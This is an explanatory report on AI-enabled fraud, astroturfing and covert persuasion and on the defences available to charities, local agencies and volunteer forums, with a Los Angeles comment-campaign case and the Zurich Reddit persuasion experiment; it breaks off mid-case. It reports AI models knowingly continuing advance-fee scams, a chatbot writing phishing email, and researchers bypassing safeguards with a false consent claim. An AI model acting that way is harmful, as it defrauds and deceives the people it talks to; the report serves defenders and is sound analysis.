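# Who Can Defend Against AI-Enabled Manipulation: Small Sites, Nonprofits and Local Institutions

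## What it takes to resist AI-enabled manipulation

AI-enabled manipulation is the use of artificial intelligence to deceive people or steer them without their knowledge. Its three main forms are fraud and impersonation, simulated public opinion, and covert persuasion. Discussion of defences tends to focus on AI developers and the largest social platforms, which employ specialists to find and remove abuse. But manipulative messages also reach charities, school offices, town accounts departments and volunteer-run hobby forums. The term "small institution" covers sites, nonprofits, local public bodies and volunteer projects like these, which have few or no staff for security or moderation.

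The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by an international group of researchers, defines manipulation as influencing people without their full awareness or understanding. Rational persuasion, by contrast, relies on honest arguments that people come to endorse. Researchers still dispute how to apply this distinction. Fraud is clearly manipulation, but it is harder to classify a chatbot that argues well for a policy and never mentions who pays for it.

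*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the views of 272 experts, puts fraud, scams and targeted manipulation of beliefs into one category of risk. That makes sense from the attacker's side, since the same models can do all of it. But defenders can stop a fraud at the point where the victim has to make a payment or give up a password, while a campaign to shift opinion has no single step where they can do this.

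### What AI changes in each form

In business email compromise, an attacker poses by email as a colleague or supplier and asks for a transfer. This used to take so much research on each target that criminals mostly aimed it at large organisations, according to *The democratisation of business email compromise fraud*, a newsletter from Talos, the threat research group at the networking company Cisco. Language models remove much of that labour. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) put the cost of generating a tailored email at $0.002 to $0.004, or $2 to $4 per thousand. That excludes the cost of sending the emails and laundering the proceeds, but small targets have still lost most of the protection that the cost of labour gave them.

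AI-written scam emails can be effective as well as cheap. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) tested a tool that looked up each recipient online, then wrote and sent a personal message. Of the recipients, 54% clicked the link, the same share as for emails written by human experts, compared with 12% for ordinary scam emails. People who click do not necessarily go on to pay, and the models of 2024 are now old. The same tools write fluently in many languages at almost no cost, so broken English is no longer much of a warning sign.

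Conversation was the other expensive part. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) had 22 people exchange messages for a week with two partners presented as human, one of which was an AI agent. People complied with 46% of the agent's requests, compared with 18% of the human operators' requests, but the size of that gap is very uncertain with so few participants. The study's interviews provide stronger evidence. In them, 145 insiders from scam compounds in Southeast Asia described operations that already use language models. In one division the researchers mapped, 87% of the staff did scripted chatting that such models could take over.

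Astroturfing, in which an organised campaign poses as the spontaneous views of many separate people, is older than AI and has often worked badly. During the Russian Internet Research Agency's 2016 operation on Twitter, 1% of users saw 70% of the content, with no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) cite that operation as an example of how expensive and slow human-run campaigns are, limits that AI could overcome. They worry about swarms of AI agents that have lasting identities and memories, pursue one aim in different voices, adapt to the replies they get, and need little supervision. One operator could run thousands of agents. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) distinguishes these swarms from plain botnets and from groups of synthetic personas that people still direct. The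 distinction matters because much of what Schroeder and colleagues describe is projection.

In covert persuasion, someone chats with an account or takes suggestions from an assistant without knowing that it is an AI or that its operator wants a particular result. The *International AI Safety Report* lists an experiment in which 1,506 people wrote about social media with the help of slanted AI suggestions. Their beliefs moved by 13 percentage points, and fewer than 30% of them detected the bias. AI makes this kind of one-to-one influence cheap. It is unclear whether tailoring the argument to the person adds much, since some studies find a gain of about three points and others find little or none. The report also notes that getting content in front of people often costs more than writing it, but this is less reassuring for a small forum, where anyone who registers gets an audience for free.

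### A fake invoice, layer by layer

Suppose a charity with ten staff receives a fake email claiming to be from the firm that prints its leaflets. The email gives the usual amount but new bank details, and requests payment by Friday. Several layers of defence could stop it.

The first defence is the AI model's refusal to write the manipulative message. The model's developer controls this, and a large company is no better off here than a charity. In *I Do Intend to Deliver* (2026), researchers gave ten models the seller's part in a marketplace scam that takes payment in advance, with 120 conversations each. Grok refused every time. Eight of the others almost always took part, and 73% of the conversations that went ahead ended in payment. In at least 133 of those paid conversations, the model had recognised the scam. Yet a year earlier, Grok had written a phishing email for the reporters of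 Reuters' *We set out to craft a phishing scam*, adding only a warning not to use it, while five rival chatbots mostly refused requests that made the fraud plain. Refusal therefore depends on the model, the version and the wording, all of which the attacker chooses. The attacker can also choose an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without its developer's controls. Some messages, such as a polite note about changed bank details, also give a model little reason to refuse. Gressel and colleagues found that commercial safety filters caught none of their romance-scam dialogues, because the messages look friendly.

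Next, the email has to be sent from somewhere, and the mail provider or the registrar that sold the domain name could shut the sender down. Kroll's *The Industrialized Fraud Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) describes how Surfside Beach, a small town in South Carolina, lost $545,000 after one email from a look-alike domain told it to switch a payment from cheque to electronic transfer. Large companies can pay someone to watch for look-alike domains and ask the host or registrar to remove the site or account. The charity cannot, and it would be watching for imitations of its own name, while this domain imitates the printer's. If the attacker has broken into the printer's real mailbox, the provider sees a normal customer sending normal mail. In an older case that didn't involve chatbots, described in NBC Washington's *$25,000 Stolen From Virginia Charity in Email Scam*, thieves got into an account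 at one of two churches handling a charity's money and used it to request a wire transfer. They also added one letter to the charity worker's address on the copy line, so the worker never saw the message.

Email checks come third. The charity's mail host and whoever manages the settings control them. One check tests whether a message came from the domain it displays, and a standard named DMARC lets the domain's owner tell receiving servers to reject mail that fails. A look-alike domain passes because the attacker owns it. Catching it requires an impersonation check, which compares the sender with a list of names and domains to protect. According to Microsoft's *Anti-phishing policies*, a guide for administrators, the company's basic mail protection includes the domain check, but the impersonation check requires a separate layer, Defender for Office 365. Even with that layer, the list of protected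 senders starts empty, and by default the software takes no action when it detects an impostor.

Price matters less than having someone to configure the protection. Microsoft used to give nonprofits free licences for Business Premium, a plan that includes Defender, but began to withdraw them in July 2025. Nonprofit Quarterly's *Microsoft axes free 365 software for nonprofits* (2025) reports that about 400,000 organisations had relied on the programme, which also covered a simpler plan. In the price list that Microsoft (2026) published for July, Premium costs nonprofits $5.50 per user per month, or $660 a year for ten people. The same update added a check on web links to the free plan, Business Basic, but this does not help with an invoice that contains only an account number. A large company has the better plan and an administrator whose job includes configuring it. One useful setting, a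 notice that the recipient does not often get email from this address, requires no paid plan, but somebody still has to make sure it is on.

The charity itself controls the fourth layer, the payment procedure. The Cisco Talos newsletter describes a volunteer-run community association whose treasurer got a transfer request that appeared to come from the chair. The names were right and the sum was ordinary, but the reason seemed vague, so the treasurer phoned the chair, who knew nothing about it. The newsletter takes the attempt as a sign that AI has made small sums worth stealing, which is plausible, though it gives no proof that AI wrote the emails. The advice that follows from this case is to call a number already on file, never one in the message. An incoming call proves little, since listeners in one study cited by the *International AI Safety Report* mistook cloned voices for the real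 speaker 80% of the time. BBB Wise Giving Alliance's *Fraud Advisory for Charities* suggests testing a first transfer to a new supplier with a small amount, but a thief's account would accept that too, so the test helps only if someone then asks the supplier whether the money arrived. Large companies have one person change a supplier's bank details and another approve the payment, but at the charity both jobs may fall to the office manager.

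After payment, recovering the money depends on both the charity's bank and the bank holding the thief's account. If the charity reports the fraud promptly, its bank can investigate and contact the other bank, but NonProfit PRO's *How Nonprofits Can Minimize Email Fraud Risk* explains that the other bank doesn't have to respond. Meanwhile, the money moves through a chain of accounts. A company that reconciles its books every day may notice in time, but the charity may not find out until the real printer asks about the missing payment.

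To recover from an attack, a charity has only its reserves and perhaps an insurance policy. CivAI's *Before the AI Cybercrime Wave*, written with the nonprofit Global Cyber Alliance, warns that a ransom or legal fees alone could force a small organisation to close. Small sums matter too. After a scam email offered $2,500 to Dan Payne's Montreal charity, which feeds homeless people, he told Global News that the donation would have fed 3,000 people (Carpenter, 2026).

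### A bot in a volunteer forum

A bot could join a residents' forum with two unpaid moderators, post helpfully about bin collections for two months, then begin to mention that nobody on its supposed street wants the planned homeless shelter. The AI developer's safeguards would have little to catch, because each post is an ordinary opinion. The bot's email provider would see only one account. The moderators control the forum's sign-up test, but a capable AI agent may well pass it.

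A large platform's advantage is mostly in detection. Schroeder and colleagues explain that detectors look for accounts whose activity is too similar to be independent. This requires many accounts to compare, but a small forum may have only one bot while the rest of its network posts on other sites. The remedies they propose, such as continuous monitoring of live traffic and warning labels on suspect posts, are mostly for platforms to run. Proof of identity would help a little, but many people lack documents or have good reason to stay anonymous, and criminals can hijack verified accounts. A forum's moderators know the regulars, which a platform does not, but they can be wrong, and a false accusation may drive out a real neighbour. They also have no payment to block or bank to call, so recovery means deleting posts and hoping that members still believe one another.

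### Defensive capacity and the security poverty line

Defensive capacity is the staff, tools, information, procedures and money that an institution can use to notice manipulation, stop it and recover. One does not easily replace another. The $660 plan is of limited use if nobody sets it up. Another charity may have received the same fake bank details last week, but that knowledge helps others only if the charities have a way to share it. Procedures cost the least, and they also protect against threats that don't involve AI. Journal of Accountancy's *How to protect nonprofits from hidden fraud risks* lists AI-driven scams among the newer threats to nonprofits but says that misappropriated assets and corruption remain the most common risks. A second signature on payments guards against those as well.

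Security specialists use the term "security poverty line" for the level of resources below which an organisation cannot protect itself adequately. The term is usually credited to Wendy Nather, a former head of security in banking and at the Texas Education Agency, who claims it in a blog post, *The Security Poverty Line, and junk food* (2011). The post applies it to organisations that "can't afford to reach an effective level of security", usually because they lack IT funds. In a rough check, Nather found that $2,000 would buy mostly old, preventive tools, plus a scanner to list faults that the organisation could not afford to fix. Such organisations rely on outside suppliers, who end up making their risk decisions for them. Free software doesn't solve the problem, because it needs skilled people to run it.

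Money later became one of several causes. Levy's *The Cybersecurity Poverty Line* credits Nather with four: money, expertise, capability and influence. Capability means being able to act at all, since nobody can secure a network that someone else runs. Influence means being able to get suppliers and partners to change. The charity lacks influence with the registrar and the thief's bank, and buying software would not provide it.

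The line is widely used, but there is no agreement on where it falls. Jisc, which provides digital services to British universities and colleges, reports in its summary of a later Nather talk that security experts, asked for the minimum set of tools, gave answers ranging from four to thirty-one. Levy, who writes for Sophos, a security vendor that sells to organizations on both sides of the line, insists that it does not depend on an organization's size. That seems right for manipulation. A community treasurer with a telephone did better than a multinational that, according to CivAI, lost $25 million in 2024 to deepfaked executives on a video call.

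Nather's post proposed building security into products before anyone buys them and offering poorer organisations hands-on help, perhaps as a community service. These remedies assign the work to different people, and those who want to protect small institutions from manipulation still disagree about which approach is best. The capacity could sit upstream, with AI developers, platforms, networks and national services that act before a message arrives. Institutions could also pool it through shared warnings and common tools, or each could build its own with paid staff, standards and training. CivAI says that collective and individual action are both necessary, which is probably true but doesn't settle where to spend additional money. An upstream safeguard can protect a charity that has never heard of invoice fraud, but nobody upstream knows whether the charity's printing company has really changed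 banks. Someone at the charity can find out with one phone call, if there is a rule requiring it and a person with time to follow it.

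## Who has defences, who loses money, and why the gap persists

Nobody seems to have counted how many charities, schools or forums have a call-back rule and someone with time to follow it. The closest figures cover cybersecurity in general and come from the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026), an annual survey of security leaders and executives.

### How institutions rate their own defences

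The survey ran from 25 August to 1 October 2025 and had 804 qualified respondents in 92 countries. Respondents rated their organisation's cyber resilience as insufficient, meeting minimum requirements, or exceeding their requirements. Overall, 17% chose "insufficient", but the share was 37% among NGOs, 23% in the public sector and 11% in the private sector. Small organisations, measured by revenue, were twice as likely as large ones to give that answer.

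The survey's sharpest difference between weak and strong organisations was in skills. Among organisations with insufficient resilience, 85% lacked critical skills or people, compared with 22% of the highly resilient. When the World Economic Forum asked respondents to pick up to three of their greatest obstacles, 57% of public bodies, 51% of NGOs and 46% of small organisations picked a shortage of expertise, compared with only 29% of large ones. Across the whole sample, 45% picked a shortage of expertise and 30% picked a lack of funds. This fits Nather's complaint that free tools need skilled people to run them, though the two obstacles are hard to separate, since a charity with more money could hire someone.

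These are self-reports, and each respondent judged their organisation against its own requirements. A charity that expects no attack can truthfully say it meets its minimum, while a bank that has just had a bad incident may rate itself insufficient. The 85% figure is also less reliable because the same person answered both questions, and someone who thinks their defences are poor will probably also say they are short of people.

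Another problem is that the World Economic Forum does not give a count of NGO respondents in its methodology. If there were 80, sampling error alone would be about ten points either way. NGOs would still be well behind private firms, so the gap is probably real even if its size is uncertain. The sample may also make NGOs look better defended than they are. The respondents included 316 heads of information security, 105 chief executives and 123 other senior executives, but a charity with ten staff has no head of information security to fill in the form, and a volunteer forum is unlikely to have received one.

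Cyber resilience also differs from resistance to manipulation. The Forum uses the term for an organisation's ability to limit the damage that serious cyber incidents do to its main goals. An organisation with excellent backups could recover from ransomware in a day and still pay a fake invoice. Conversely, the community treasurer who phoned the chair might well have rated the association's cyber resilience as insufficient. The two overlap somewhat, since respondents with insufficient resilience ranked fraud and phishing second among their cyber worries, after ransomware. But the resilience question has little bearing on a bot in a residents' forum. The figures are best read as a rough guide to who has trained staff.

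NGOs do attract attacks. Bosco, Daniel and Reitinger, in *Closing the cyber equity gap*, report that the CyberPeace Institute, a nonprofit that helps NGOs with security, has recorded more than 600,000 digital threats against them since 2018. The threats they describe are mostly phishing attempts and exposed passwords. An exposed password may never lead to an attack, and the total doesn't show how many attempts succeeded. All three hold posts at nonprofits that work on cybersecurity, and they argue for a fund to support such work.

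### What the loss figures leave out

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 1,008,597 complaints of online crime in 2025, with losses of $20.877 billion. According to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), 22,364 of these complaints (about 2%) contained information related to AI, with losses of $893 million (about 4% of the total). The FBI did not record AI as a category before 2025, so these figures cannot show a trend.

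The count depends on what victims notice. Someone who sees a fake video of a celebrity recommending an investment may suspect AI and say so, but a person who received a well-written email about changed bank details has no reason to mention AI. The shares by type of crime, calculated here from the FBI tables, fit that pattern.

| Type of crime | All complaints | Complaints mentioning AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
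| Investment fraud | 72,984 | 4,356 | 6.0% |
| Employment fraud | 24,688 | 691 | 2.8% |
| Romance and confidence fraud | 23,159 | 626 | 2.7% |
| Government impersonation | 32,424 | 260 | 0.8% |
| Business email compromise | 24,768 | 135 | 0.5% |
| Phishing and spoofing | 191,561 | 803 | 0.4% |

The lowest shares belong to crimes that often arrive as ordinary email, which language models can write cheaply and with little trace. It is hard to believe that criminals used AI in only 135 cases of business email compromise. Some of the difference may be real, though, because old templates still work and not every criminal bothers with new tools.

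The FBI compares the $632 million lost to investment scams that mentioned AI with the more than $8 billion lost to investment scams overall, and infers that many victims don't realise how far AI may be involved. The inference is probably right, but the comparison can't establish it, because the gap would be the same if people had run the other scams from scripts, without AI.

Some errors inflate the count. A victim may blame AI for a fake that a person made, and a complaint about a bogus "AI trading" product might count as AI-related even if the criminals used no AI. Still, the undercount is likely to be much larger. If victims recognised AI in half the cases where criminals used it, the true number of complaints would be about 45,000, and if they recognised it in one case out of ten, about 224,000. Nobody knows the real recognition rate, and it will change, because better fakes should lower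 it and publicity about deepfakes should raise it. The 2026 count could therefore rise or fall even if criminals do nothing differently. Many victims also never report, according to *New FBI Report*, a summary by AARP, the American association for older people.

According to the FBI, people aged 60 and over reported losses of $7.748 billion in 2025, 59% more than in 2024, while their complaints rose 37% to 201,266. Complaints that mentioned AI accounted for $352 million of these losses, or about $112,000 per complaint, compared with about $28,000 per AI-related complaint from everyone else. Yet older people mentioned AI in only 1.6% of their complaints, compared with 2.4% for everyone else. They may encounter different scams, or they may be less likely to recognise AI. If they are less likely to recognise it, the reported figures understate their AI-related losses more than other people's.

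The report has no equivalent figures for small institutions. The FBI sorts complaints by age, state and type of crime but not by size of organisation, so a multinational and a parish council that each pay a fake supplier are counted together. Complaints of business email compromise that mentioned AI averaged about $224,000 in losses, compared with $123,000 for all such complaints. This is only a faint clue about who recognises AI. Criminals may save voice cloning for bigger targets, or bigger victims may be able to afford investigators who can tell them what happened. If the second explanation matters, the lack of money that leaves small institutions without defences also keeps them out of the AI count.

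### Regions and languages with weaker protection

The shortage of skills also varies by region. In the World Economic Forum survey, 65% of organisations in Latin America and the Caribbean and 63% in sub-Saharan Africa said they lacked the people and skills to meet their security goals. Respondents in those regions were also less confident in their resilience, while those in the Middle East and North Africa were very confident.

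National scores can hide how little protection reaches ordinary people. *From Maturity Models to Ground Truth* (Albayaydh and Flechais, 2026) examines the most widely used score of national cybersecurity capacity, which assessors have applied more than 120 times in over 85 countries. Assessors hold workshops with officials, regulators, companies and civil society groups and then rate the country's institutions. An awareness campaign can therefore raise the score whether or not anyone understood it. The paper's fieldwork is on smart homes in Jordan, which has a data protection law and a national cybersecurity strategy. It describes a household there in which a domestic worker may not know that the living-room camera streams to someone's phone, and would have no obvious place to complain if she did.

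Albayaydh and Flechais say the gap depends on whether people can understand their protections, who holds power in the home, and whether people can get redress and afford the technology. Their evidence is about privacy rather than manipulation, but a rural school that has never heard of a national fraud service could be in the same position.

*Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* describes a "double asymmetry" in many African languages. Scarce training data means models write these languages less well, which limits automated campaigns, but it also weakens automated moderation, fact-checking and the detection of coordinated accounts. Moderation tools can flag innocent posts and miss abuse in local slang. Attackers can get around their own difficulty by mixing languages, translating into a regional or colonial language, or paying a local person to fix the text. Volunteer moderators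 have fewer options, though knowing the language themselves helps a lot in a small group.

Low connectivity gives some protection, but less than it might seem. About 36% of people in the International Telecommunication Union's Africa region used the internet in 2025, compared with 74% worldwide. But those online include journalists, teachers, politicians and religious leaders, who can spread a false story by radio and word of mouth. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* warns that a correction posted online may not reach people who heard the story offline.

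In some places the government is behind the manipulation, so small institutions can't count on a national service for help. During Uganda's 2021 election, Facebook suspended government-linked accounts for coordinated inauthentic behaviour, and Ugandans then lost access to Facebook.

### Why small targets could go without defences

Lack of money and skills explains part of the gap. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, attribute another part to incentives. They describe "trailing-edge organizations" that run old software, understaff their security and are slow to install fixes. They cite British government figures showing that only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, 40% used two-factor authentication and 19% had trained staff in the past year.

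They explain that this neglect was often a reasonable bet. Attackers spend another dollar on an attack only if it brings back more than a dollar. Before AI, skilled people had to do much of the work, there were far fewer of them than vulnerable organisations, and some feared arrest. Most vulnerable organisations therefore escaped notice, and a year without an attack gave them no reason to raise their security budgets.

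For a defender, whether protection is worth buying depends partly on how likely a loss is. Suppose a charity has a 1% chance each year of losing $5,000 to a fake invoice. Its expected loss is $50 a year, so the $660 mail plan from the fake-invoice example would cost more than it could save. If the chance rises to 20%, the expected loss is $1,000, and the plan is worth buying if it stops about two-thirds of the losses.

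An attack is profitable when the success rate multiplied by the victim's loss is greater than the cost per target. The figures below are invented for illustration. They assume that one attempt in 200 gets money into the thief's account, which is much harder than getting someone to click a link. The three costs could represent a couple of hours of human research and writing, a few minutes of human checking on AI drafts, and a nearly automatic process.

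| Target | Loss if the attack works | Expected take per attempt | Profit at $50 per target | Profit at $5 | Profit at $0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large company | $500,000 | $2,500 | $2,450 | $2,495 | $2,499.50 |
| Town accounts office | $50,000 | $250 | $200 | $245 | $249.50 |
| Ten-person charity | $4,000 | $20 | –$30 | $15 | $19.50 |
| Community club | $600 | $3 | –$47 | –$2 | $2.50 |
| One small donor | $40 | $0.20 | –$49.80 | –$4.80 | –$0.30 |

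When an attack costs $50 per target, the charity is safe because robbing it loses money. The charity becomes worth attacking at $5, and the club at 50 cents. The large company was always worth attacking, so the fall in cost hardly affects it. An attacker with only a few skilled people would still assign them to the large company, where each attempt earns the most. Small targets become exposed when an attempt is both cheap and needs almost no human time.

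The table leaves out costs that thieves face only after a success, such as renting a bank account to receive the money and paying someone to move it. If these come to $200 per theft, targeting the club is still profitable at 50 cents a message, with an expected take of $2, but targeting the small donor is never profitable, even if the message is free. AI makes messages cheaper, but it may reduce the cost of moving stolen money much less. Banks that make moving it more expensive could therefore protect the smallest targets, who have no other way to make themselves unattractive to thieves.

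The victim can also lose much more than the thief gains. Murphy and Stone note that the WannaCry ransomware of 2017 caused more than $4 billion in damage, but victims sent only about $250,000 to the attackers. With a fake invoice, the loss and the gain are close. A fake campaign against a homeless shelter may involve no theft, and the relevant figure is then how much blocking the shelter is worth to whoever pays for the bots.

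Cheap attacks are also harder to deter. If an attempt costs $50, a charity that halves its chance of falling for a scam may deter attackers. If an attempt costs a few cents, that chance has to fall almost to zero before they give up. Checking a request by phone still protects the charity's money, but it won't stop the emails.

Murphy and Stone expect AI to make it harder for organisations to get by with weak defences, because attackers can hand over much of the work to AI, people with little technical knowledge can join in, and investigators will have fewer human habits to trace them by. They predict that many organisations will invest more in defence only after serious damage, which a charity with small reserves may not survive.

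Attackers might hold back to avoid provoking a government response, but Murphy and Stone argue that restraint gets harder to coordinate as the number of attackers grows, and that attackers can't predict how much damage they will cause. The group accused of the 2021 Colonial Pipeline attack, for example, said it had not intended the fuel shortages that followed.

Murphy and Stone's main example, Equifax, is a more awkward problem for their argument. The American credit reporting company had plenty to lose and the money to protect itself. Years before intruders took the records of about 148 million Americans in 2017, an internal audit had found eight deficiencies in how the company installed software fixes, but Equifax didn't act in time. Rational neglect can't fully explain that, and Murphy and Stone accept that inertia and internal confusion matter too. Their evidence also isn't mainly about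 manipulation. Still, the economic argument seems to fit fraud at least as well as hacking, because a persuasive message can work without a software flaw.

### When only some defenders can afford AI

Defenders can also use AI, but better-off organisations are adopting it first. According to the World Economic Forum, larger organisations use AI security tools more than small organisations, governments and NGOs do. In its survey, 54% of all respondents named limited knowledge and skills as an obstacle to adopting these tools.

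*Strategic commitments shape collective cybersecurity under AI inequality* (Bashir, Shamszaman and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory to study the effects of such inequality. Its basic model has a group of attackers, who choose whether to attack, and a group of defenders, who choose whether to pay for defence. Each side's payoff depends on what the other does. Rather than calculating the best strategy, members tend to copy whoever in their own group is doing better, with some randomness. The researchers work out which combination of behaviours the two groups spend the most time in over the long run.

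Attacking a defended target is profitable when *b*(1 – *p*) > *c*, where *b* is the attacker's gain, *p* is the chance that the defence works and *c* is the cost of attacking. This is the condition from the fraud example, with 1 – *p* as the success rate. A defender under attack is better off paying for protection when *p*(*d* + *w*) > *k*, where *d* is the benefit of avoiding a breach, *w* is the loss from one and *k* is the cost of defence.

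In one of Bashir and colleagues' settings, the defence works only 9% of the time. Defending is worth about 0.07 but costs 0.34, so defenders give up. Attacking brings in at least 0.47 and costs 0.29, so the attacks continue. In another setting, the defence works 54% of the time. Defending is worth 0.51 and costs 0.41, while attacking a defended target earns 0.11 and costs 0.18, so defenders keep defending and attackers stop. The numbers are on an abstract scale and don't come from measured losses, so they show only how the outcome can flip.

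Bashir and colleagues then let defenders choose between strong, expensive AI protection and weak, cheap protection. Most come to choose the weak kind because of the cost, and attacks persist. Adding a small group that always buys strong protection, such as government agencies, security vendors or regulated institutions, leads others to copy them. But this alone does not make the system secure or leave defenders better off overall, because strong protection still costs too much. When a subsidy removes the extra cost for the committed group, strong protection spreads much further, successful attacks fall and defenders do better. The subsidy consistently works better than commitment alone across a wide range of simulated settings.

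This result is appealing because a government could improve security for many by paying for a few defenders. But it depends heavily on copying. In the model, a weak defender who sees a strong one doing well can switch to the stronger defence. A charity below the security poverty line may see that the county government has better protection and still be unable to copy it. The subsidy would probably have to reach such institutions directly, but the model's committed group consists of organisations that are already relatively strong.

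The attackers in the model also don't choose their victims, whereas Murphy and Stone describe attackers who look for the best return. If real attackers do choose, protecting the committed few could shift some attacks onto everyone else, at least until the others have strong protection too.

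## Three small institutions that met AI-written manipulation

In Bashir and colleagues' model, every defender knows what it is defending against. Real institutions often don't, or find out months later, as happened to a regional air-quality regulator and a discussion forum. A volunteer software project could see its attacker from the start, but not the person behind it. It is still disputed whether AI wrote anything in the regulator's case.

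### The air district's inbox

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. It is a large agency with its own cybersecurity team, and it is small only in that its public comment system was built to handle few comments. Most agenda items draw fewer than ten.

In June 2025 its board was due to vote on two rules that had been nearly two years in the making. They would have charged fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters and set rising sales targets for electric ones, but would not have banned gas appliances. The district estimated that the rules would prevent about 2,500 premature deaths. More than 20,000 emails opposing the rules arrived before the vote. On 6 June the board rejected them 7–5 and sent them back to a committee.

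The emails came through CiviClick, a Washington, D.C. company that sells advocacy software advertised as AI-powered. Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had hired CiviClick. The company's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, said it had contacted more than half a million people in the region from its database of advocates, according to the Los Angeles Times investigation that Government Technology reprinted as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*.

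The district's staff were the first to notice something wrong, from reading the emails. One message thanked Wayne Nastri, the district's executive officer, for opposing a rule that his agency had drafted. Several others carried different people's names but came from the same CiviClick address, Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* The district told Planning Magazine for *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI* that it had also looked at language patterns and metadata, the technical information attached to each message.

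The staff then contacted 172 of the people named on the emails and asked whether they had sent them. Of the five who replied, two said yes and three said they knew nothing about the emails. The district decided that five replies were too few to judge the whole batch.

That was the right call, because even if the five were a random draw from everyone named, three denials would be compatible with anything from about 15% to 95% of the emails being unauthorised, or roughly 3,000 to 19,000 messages. The five were probably not random, since someone who never wrote a letter might be angry enough to answer, or might take the district's question for a scam and delete it. If the 167 who didn't reply could have gone either way, the replies alone are compatible with any share between 2% and 99%. A Sierra Club campaigner later reached four more people on the list, and all four denied writing, according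 to QOSHE's copy of a Fast Company article, *Does the public comment system have an AI problem?* (2026). The Sierra Club supported the rules, and it isn't clear how the campaigner chose whom to call. Still, seven denials from nine people make it hard to believe that the unauthorised letters were just a few clerical errors.

CiviClick denies sending any email without consent. Clevinger has also denied that the company used AI in this campaign, though he confirmed that it offers clients AI to personalise messages. The company says its software asks a supporter a few questions, such as how a tax rise would affect the family budget, and then tailors an email from the answers. It also uses AI to predict who is likely to respond. Klink said the campaign had educated residents about the cost of the rules and made it easy for them to contact the board. He did not answer questions about who paid for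 it or how much it cost. He is also a partner at California Strategies, a lobbying firm whose clients include Sempra, the parent company of the Southern California Gas Company, which opposed the rules.

The argument over AI has somewhat obscured the one over consent. Whether a person or AI wrote the letter, a resident who answered CiviClick's questions, read the draft and pressed send has commented, and one whose name was used without permission has not. Some of the three denials could have come from people who clicked through a form in a hurry and had forgotten it by the time the district wrote to them.

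Nobody can say whether the emails changed the result. Klink said they "made a massive difference in turning the tide", but that was in a sponsored article, a form of advertising, in a campaign trade magazine. Unnamed agency insiders told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the board. Their view deserves more weight, although any who wanted the rules to pass would have reason to think so. The board was under plenty of other pressure. By Klink's count, almost 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups opposed the rules. The gas company and its allies had spent months urging mayors to object. The local US attorney, a Trump appointee, had threatened a legal challenge, and a federal appeals court had already struck down Berkeley's ban on gas in new buildings. About 250 people joined the meeting, many of them worried about costs.

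The vote was close enough that the emails could have mattered. One changed vote would have produced a 6–6 tie, and two would have passed the rules. But none of the reporting names a board member whom the emails persuaded.

The public learned of this in February 2026, eight months after the vote, when the Los Angeles Times published findings from public records requests. Environmental groups asked the state attorney general, Rob Bonta, and the Los Angeles district attorney to investigate. Twenty-two state and local officials then made the same request to Bonta and four district attorneys, according to a Sierra Club press release on CleanTechnica, *California Lawmakers Urge Attorney General to Investigate AI Astroturf Campaign*. Their letter also covered a similar campaign in the San Francisco Bay Area. No formal investigation had begun when Takemura wrote in about March, and no public sign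 of one seems to have appeared by December 2026.

Staff at the Bay Area air district recommended delaying a rule on gas water heaters by a year after receiving dozens of letters against the rule. Green (2026) found in *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* that a software company using AI had sent at least 85 of those letters for a business group.

Legislators moved faster than prosecutors. State senator Christopher Cabaldon, a former mayor, introduced SB 1159 the day after the Los Angeles Times story. LegiScan's record, *CA SB1159* (2026), shows no vote against it in either chamber, and the governor signed it on 30 September. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026) bars anyone from knowingly using AI to falsely represent that a real person submitted information to a government agency. AI systems also don't count as members of the public under the state's main laws on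 open meetings and public records. People may still use AI to help with their own comments, as long as they submit roughly as much as one person could ordinarily produce. The law should take effect on 1 January 2027.

It is doubtful that this would have helped the air district much. The ban applies only where somebody used AI, so if Clevinger's denial is true, it would not cover the campaign that prompted it, even if every letter was unauthorised. The section that creates the ban sets no penalty. Agencies may use the detection tools that a separate state law requires large AI developers to provide, but the district received text, and those tools check audio, images and video, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 1159* (2026). An older California law on undisclosed bots covers deception meant to produce a sale or sway a vote in an election,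 so it does not cover attempts to sway an air board's vote.

The committee's staff said they weren't sure what effect the bill would have, since no agency had been treating AI systems as people. Two civil liberties groups, Oakland Privacy and the First Amendment Coalition, opposed it. They objected that officials would have no clear criteria for deciding which comments came from humans, and could decide accurately only by questioning people who are entitled to comment under an alias. An agency could also ignore an inconvenient records request by declaring that an AI wrote it. That seems a real risk, particularly for journalists and campaigners who file the same request with many agencies at once.

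The district lost staff time in the episode, and perhaps two years' work on the rules. When Takemura wrote, the rules had no date for returning to the board. The district is also considering a secure comment portal and some form of human verification, which would make commenting harder for everyone.

### Four months on r/ChangeMyView

Unlike the air district, which had paid staff and the names of the supposed senders, the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView has volunteer moderators and nearly four million pseudonymous members. Members post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to anyone whose reply changes their mind, even slightly. The forum's rules forbid undisclosed AI comments.

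Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted AI-written replies there from accounts that looked like those of ordinary members. They assigned posts at random to one of three kinds of reply, according to a draft paper that they later decided not to publish. For the first, the language model saw only the post. For the second, another model first guessed the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier comments, and the reply used those guesses. For the third, the researchers trained a model on comments that had won deltas. A person read each reply before it went up.

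Some of the replies used invented identities, including a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The researchers also falsely told the models that the users had given informed consent. Developers' safeguards cannot check such a claim, and a paid astroturfer could make it just as easily.

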